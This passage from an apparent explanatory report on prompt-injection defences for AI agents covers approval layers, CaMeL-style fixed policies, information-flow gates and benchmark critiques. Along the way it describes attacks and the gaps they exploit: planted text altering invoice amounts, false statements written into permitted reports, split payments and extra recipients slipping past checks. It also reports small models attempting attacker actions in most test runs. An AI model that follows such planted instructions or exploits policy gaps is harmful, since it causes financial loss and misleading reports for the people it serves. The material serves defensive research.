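A cap on requests is easy to impose, and it would suit the invoice run, where more than five or six requests would be suspicious. But even with a cap of one request, severe actions occurred in about one run in six without a fixed policy.

These percentages follow from assumptions about the reviewer, and nobody has tested the approval and taint layers with real models or people. The conclusion that approval alone fails against unlimited requests is more robust, since it holds for any reviewer who makes independent mistakes at a steady rate. But a real reviewer might become suspicious after the third strange request and stop the run, which the formula doesn't allow for.

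Aljumaily and colleagues tested the fixed policies on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks on each. Under the strictest policy, the models still tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, respectively, but the action went through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Every attack that got through was on the same task, in which the agent wrote a false statement into a report it was allowed to write. The policy did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks that either model completed, and it raised the smaller model's share from 50% to 71% because it also blocked the model's own mistakes.

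The researchers wrote the policy's permissions for each task by hand, and the same permissions defined which actions counted as attacks, so a very low failure rate was partly built into the test. A real policy would not have this advantage.

### What strict limits still allow

A policy that checks the payee doesn't check whether the invoice is accurate. If message 17 gives a real supplier's bill as £4,910 instead of £1,940, the assistant might overpay an approved account within the £5,000 limit. The fraudster gains nothing unless the supplier is part of the scheme, but the firm still has to recover the money. The false report in the Qwen tests is the same kind of failure, a wrong value in a field that the agent is allowed to fill in. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more checks on the details of an action cannot remove this kind of failure.

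Summaries are especially prone to this problem because they consist entirely of such content. CaMeL can guarantee that the quarantined model's summary of the inbox will not trigger a payment, but not that the summary mentions the contract deadline. Labels show where a statement came from, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe it.

Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Ten payments of £1,000 each stay within a limit of £5,000 per payment, so the firm also needs a limit on the weekly total. Restrictions on content, such as the rule that the outside auditor should receive only summary totals, are harder to enforce. Hossain and colleagues built a gate that records which files the agent made from which data and blocks an action if the result would break the user's rule. In tests with one small model, harm occurred in 52 of 120 attack runs without the gate and 6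 with it, while the number of ordinary runs completed fell from 104 to 100. When the gate ignored the links between files, harm occurred in 18 attack runs.

CaMeL's policies normally check one tool call at a time, though the labels carry some information about earlier steps. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to check a whole plan before it runs. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from sending any email after it has opened the payroll file.

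These limits depend on people writing the right rules. Of 33 harmful actions that Aljumaily and colleagues tried against their policies, a simple list of permitted tools allowed 27, basic checks on the details allowed 18, more careful checks allowed six and the strictest policy allowed one. The basic checks missed tricks such as an extra address in a list of recipients. When each rule in the strictest policy had a one-in-five chance of being missing, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62.

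Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining policies as one of CaMeL's main limitations. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such rules himself. A bookkeeper shouldn't have to write them, so a vendor would need to supply sensible defaults, but the vendor doesn't know the firm's suppliers.

### The objection from lost usefulness

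Strict limits work best when every situation has been planned for, but people use AI agents because they can handle unplanned ones. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that benchmarks have hidden this conflict. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence that forbids such changes blocks few tasks. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence can ignore all of them with almost no effect on its results.

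Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 60 tasks that all require both. CaMeL and other defences that fix the plan first became far less useful on it, and agents using some filters that remove suspicious text completed almost no tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that almost none of the 10 defences they tested was ready for real use. However, the main comparison used GPT-4o, an old model, and the team includes everyone who developed AgentSys, a competitor to some of these defences. A benchmark in which every task needs a new plan is also as unrepresentative as one in which hardly any do. Still, the weakness is real, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same cause behind most of CaMeL's failures.

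*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples of jobs that no planner could write out beforehand. In one, an agent looks up invoices through an online service and finds that the service has moved to a new address, so it has to read the documentation and adjust. In the other, a coding agent has to fix failing tests, and each repair changes what fails next.

One argument for restricting agents is that most organisations don't need one that can do anything. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", a trade-off the researchers consider worthwhile. The argument is convincing for an office assistant that does the same job every week, but less so for a general assistant whose selling point is that it can take on any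 request.

Another argument is that better models will lose less from planning in advance. The smaller losses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 support this, since a stronger planner can foresee more of what might happen. But no planner can foresee the contents of an error message that doesn't exist yet. Stronger models also tend to resist injections better, so the restrictions may help them less.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* recommends letting the agent revise its plan and policy during the run, with security checks on the changes. This makes the agent more useful but gives planted text a new way to influence what it does. In one example, planted text leads the agent to set a larger amount.

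Fixing the plan and limiting the actions are separate measures, and a firm can give up the first while keeping the second. An assistant that rewrites its plan after every message still can't pay an account that isn't on the bank's list. A hijacked plan could waste time or produce a misleading report, but the limit on losses would remain. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar compromise in information-flow control, in which the agent may work freely with untrusted data and the system blocks it only from reaching certain dangerous actions.

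For the office assistant, the dangerous action is paying a new or changed account. The harness could pay listed suppliers automatically and hold everything else for the bookkeeper, who might get one or two such requests a month and would have time to phone the supplier. The firm would lose very little. For the agent that fixes failing tests, any command might be dangerous and the useful ones are hard to list. Its owner could let it run any command in a sandbox that holds no passwords or customer data and has no internet connection. The agent would keep most of its freedom, but someone would still have to review the finished code before using it.
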